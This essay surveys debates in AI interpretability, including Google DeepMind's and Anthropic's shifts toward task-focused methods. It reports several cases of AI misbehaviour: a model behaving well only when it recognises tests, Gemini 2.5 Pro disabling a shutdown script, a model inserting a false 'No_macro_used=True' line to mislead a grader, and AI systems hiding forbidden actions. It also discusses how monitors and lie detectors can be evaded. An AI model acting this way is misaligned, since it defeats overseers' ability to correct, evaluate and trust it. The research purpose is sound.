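A doctor and a refused loan applicant need different things from an explanation, and interpretability researchers disagree about which of these needs to plan for. Some want a full account of how networks work, which could serve every purpose. Others choose particular jobs and use whatever method does each one best. Some critics doubt that tracing mechanisms is worth much effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted its aim from full understanding to particular jobs, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later.

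### The hope of reading a network like source code

The modern goal of full understanding comes from the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. According to Barez and colleagues, the programme treated a network as a set of readable features connected by algorithms that people can understand. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning compiled software back into readable source code. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their reasons for pursuing it. They said that people keep discovering unexpected abilities in models years after training, and that reading the computation might explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody has built yet.

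Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to a reader's notes, he argued that a model with harmful aims is much harder to detect when nobody knows why it does what it does.

Someone who understood a network's whole mechanism could answer questions that nobody had thought to ask, whereas a tool built for one job helps with only one kind of question. Full understanding would have helped with a model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, since a tester had no particular reason to try that year.

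Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and match the network more rigorously.

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original circuits and is now at Goodfire, offers more optimistic evidence. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed in superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. In the best-known example, an image network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped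 find that circuit, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started by responding to one thing and expanded from there. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools.

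If this holds up, researchers could study a network's own neurons without needing a substitute such as a transcoder. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Good labels are also weak evidence by themselves, since Heap and colleagues got them from random networks. A second Goodfire result, reported by testingthewaters, is more reassuring. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on the strong ones. Researchers would still have to show how the labelled neurons combine to produce an answer, and nobody outside the leading companies can check whether their unpublished designs are as readable.

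The goal of full understanding still attracts commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. The team later called this a tactical mistake in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would let anyone do.

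The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on particular tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models unlearn things also went poorly. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, that autoencoders are good at suggesting ideas researchers hadn't expected. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools do better. One of these is the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations.

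The team now tries to tie each project to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward something the team wants to be able to do with future models. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, and the researchers didn't need to know how Claude recognised a test.

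The subtracted direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened, but says researchers have to check for it.

In another example, researchers investigated a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it was told that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when prompted to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

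The Google DeepMind team also explains why full reverse engineering looks distant. Autoencoders still leave large errors, and larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Models now use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has succeeded so far by studying the clear part. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. The team still wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several.

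### What a focus on useful tasks could miss

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that choosing projects by whether they will be useful within ten years might rule out the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. The team accepts that the commenter might be right and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity. It thinks too many already do, but admits that it can't easily tell how many are doing ambitious work.

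Google DeepMind's own main example gives the critics some support. According to Google DeepMind, the Sonnet 4.5 work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not very helpful during the research. Google DeepMind suggests that this approach works for Lindsey's team partly because the team has early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something interesting.

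*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different objection. A method can improve a score without helping researchers understand the model, and vice versa. Studying internals takes a lot of effort, and if researchers judge it only by whether it beats easier methods, they will keep whatever improves the score and drop work that taught them something. The Sonnet 4.5 work fits this worry, since it repaired a test without explaining much about how Claude recognises tests.

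The objection is weaker against tasks that test understanding. Google DeepMind's examples include finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting what will happen when someone changes part of its internal state. Someone who can reliably make such predictions has the kind of mechanistic understanding that ambitious researchers want. The two sides therefore disagree more about how long a line of research should continue without passing such a test than about what would count as success.

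### Is mechanism the right level to study?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the goal of full understanding in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour won't reduce to a few readable mechanisms, and that researchers should work from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a network's activity.

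A commenter on Gao's post asks what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about the model, the commenter thinks nobody can achieve it, because the world is very detailed, the network learns much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument about object recognition.

The commenter also considers a more modest version of full understanding, in which a person could answer any particular question about the model given plenty of time, roughly as a mechanic with a good manual can for a car. The person wouldn't have to hold the whole model in their head, but would need a reliable way to look things up. That reliability is also hard to achieve, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, as they did for the small XOR network.

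These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will fully understand a large model, but partial knowledge of a mechanism can still be useful. Swapping Texas for California predictably changed Claude's answer, even though most of the model remained unexplained. The top-down approach also often uses internal states, such as the direction that researchers subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, so someone who gives up on tracing circuits can still have reasons to look inside the network.

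### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

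Reading a model's text may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have done things their developers didn't want, such as launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey's team has put considerable work into Anthropic's investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents. The investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

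Google DeepMind was partly reacting to disappointing results, whereas Lindsey's two reasons are about what safety work needs now and would apply even if full understanding were achievable. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise. But a growing need for these tools doesn't make them reliable. In the CHIVE experiments, activation readers failed to improve predictions on questions like which part of a prompt caused a behaviour.

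### Tracing replies in Russian to the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. The outputs didn't show why, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the cause with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's real first language was Russian. NLA descriptions contain many false statements, so this explanation was only a lead.

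The word "vodka" in the prompt wasn't necessary for Claude to reply in Russian. Claude still did so when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", and the descriptions had referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared.

They then examined five transcripts in which Claude had switched languages, to a different one in each. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before Claude used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This made it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random, but it didn't show why Claude had switched to those particular languages.

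The researchers suspected a fault in Claude's training data because Claude seemed so fixed on a language with so little evidence for it. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer a user's "real" language from faint signs and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

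Finding the faulty data was confirmation that doesn't depend on the NLA being faithful, because the data would exist even if every NLA description were false. It doesn't prove that the data caused every foreign reply. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the replies stop. The NLA may not have been essential, since older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, but it gave researchers something specific to look for.

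### Investigating whether a model meant to deceive

Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the code, or it might be confused. People will respond very differently to sabotage than to confusion, so investigators need a rigorous account of what happened and why.

Anthropic faced a milder version of this question in 2026, when it asked whether Opus 4.6 had meant to mislead the user by reporting 491 although its rigged tool had returned 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the NLA descriptions only at the point where Claude wrote the answer. They concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive the user.

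The attribution graph is good evidence of where 491 came from but much weaker evidence about intent. The conclusion that Claude had no plan rests partly on not finding signs of one, and an NLA can miss things, as it did in the blackmail test.

The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, examined a coding task from training that the model had been told to complete without macros, which are small stored routines. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output mentioned none of this.

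A reader can check the false statement against the code, but the motive comes from the NLA. The line is suspicious enough to make the motive believable, but that is also a reason for caution, because a language model asked to describe the situation might come up with the same story. Investigators could test the motive by removing every sign of a grader from the prompt and checking whether the false line disappears.

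### How much faithfulness does each job need?

These cases involve different jobs, and an explanation that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

| Job | What has to be true | How people can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Good ideas come up often enough to be worth testing | Test the hypothesis |
| Debugging | The cause it names is real | Remove the cause and see whether the behaviour stops |
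| Monitoring | Alarms go with the behaviour, at known error rates | Try it on cases where the answer is known |
| Justifying a decision to a person | The stated reason decided this particular case | Rerun the model on changed inputs, if they have access |
| Certifying that a model has no hidden aim | The account covers everything that could affect its behaviour | No reliable check exists yet |

An unfaithful suggestion does little harm if researchers can test it quickly. If only one idea in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, they can expect to spend about ten hours finding a cause, which would be worthwhile for a fault in a major model. Debugging needs a more accurate explanation, but only of the part that someone wants to change.

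A probe that reliably responds to misbehaviour is useful as a monitor even if nobody knows what it is responding to, but its error rates matter a great deal. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the conversations without misbehaviour. It will raise about 1,080 alarms, of which about 1,000 are false. That is manageable if someone can review each flagged conversation, but the alarms would be a terrible basis for punishing users automatically.

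Alarms can also stop tracking misbehaviour when the model changes. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". This detector could get a perfect score on a test and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

Justifying a decision is much more demanding, although it concerns only one case. As in the lender example, an explanation that matches the model for 95% of applicants can still be wrong about why one applicant was refused. The readable models that Rudin recommends have a clear advantage for this job when they are accurate enough.

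Certification is the only job in the table that seems to need something close to full understanding. To rule out a hidden aim, an auditor would have to know that nothing in the unexplained part of the model could produce one.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Confirming one hidden aim is enough to show that a model has one, but a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found an aim that was there. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, an auditor with an NLA discovered the hidden motive in at most 15% of its attempts, so a similar search of a new model that found nothing would provide almost no reassurance.

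Using several search methods helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and each of three methods would detect it half the time, with no false alarms. If their failures are independent, all three would miss it one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Finding nothing then lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 1.4%. If all three methods miss the same aims, using three is no better than using one, and the chance falls only to about 5.3%.

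Three tools that read the same activations may well miss the same things. An interpretability tool therefore adds the most when it detects things that reading the model's text would miss. But estimating how much it adds requires knowing detection rates, which researchers measure on aims they have implanted. An aim that arose during ordinary training might be much harder to find.

Incomplete tools can also miss a model's aim without anyone noticing, because the network may contain concepts that aren't on an autoencoder's list. Testing the model's behaviour doesn't make up for this if the model recognises tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

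The difficulty of showing that a model contains no deception is perhaps the best argument for continuing research that aims at full understanding. Even with better tools for particular jobs, a search that finds nothing may never be convincing evidence that nothing is there. The same difficulty is a reason not to rely on that research succeeding in time. Nanda thinks the field has focused too narrowly on completely reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception. Until someone can do that, auditors can report what they looked for and how often their methods find it when it is present, but they can't certify that it is absent.

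### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about a disease, the climate or some other part of the world. Even full understanding of the network wouldn't be enough for this. Oh and Jin describe a chain with two links:

the world ← model ← explanation

They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model might not describe the world, because the model can get the right outcomes through a different process from the one that produces them in the world.

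A network trained to predict eclipses from a long list of past dates might learn to count months, because similar eclipses recur about every 223 lunar months. A perfectly faithful explanation would be that the network adds 223 lunar months to the date of an earlier eclipse. An astronomer would learn nothing from this about the Moon passing into the Earth's shadow, and a more detailed account of the network's circuits would only describe the counting in more detail.

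One could reply that scientists can rely on a model that tracks the world well without knowing why it works. Oh and Jin agree, but only for predictions. An astronomer could reasonably believe the network's prediction of the next eclipse date. But a claim about what causes eclipses needs evidence from outside the chain, such as an established theory, a similar system that scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

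Oh and Jin distinguish between claims about how something actually works and claims about how it might work. An accurate model and a faithful explanation can't establish how something actually works without outside evidence. They can help support a hypothesis about how it might work, but to be worth taking seriously, the hypothesis still needs some connection to existing theory, other evidence or a possible test, because otherwise scientists can't tell a real clue from a quirk of the training data.

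Faithfulness still matters when scientists only want hypotheses to test. A faithful explanation gives them a hypothesis based on a pattern that helped the model predict real outcomes. If the explanation isn't faithful, the hypothesis may come from the explanation method instead, and scientists have little reason to expect it to be better than a guess.
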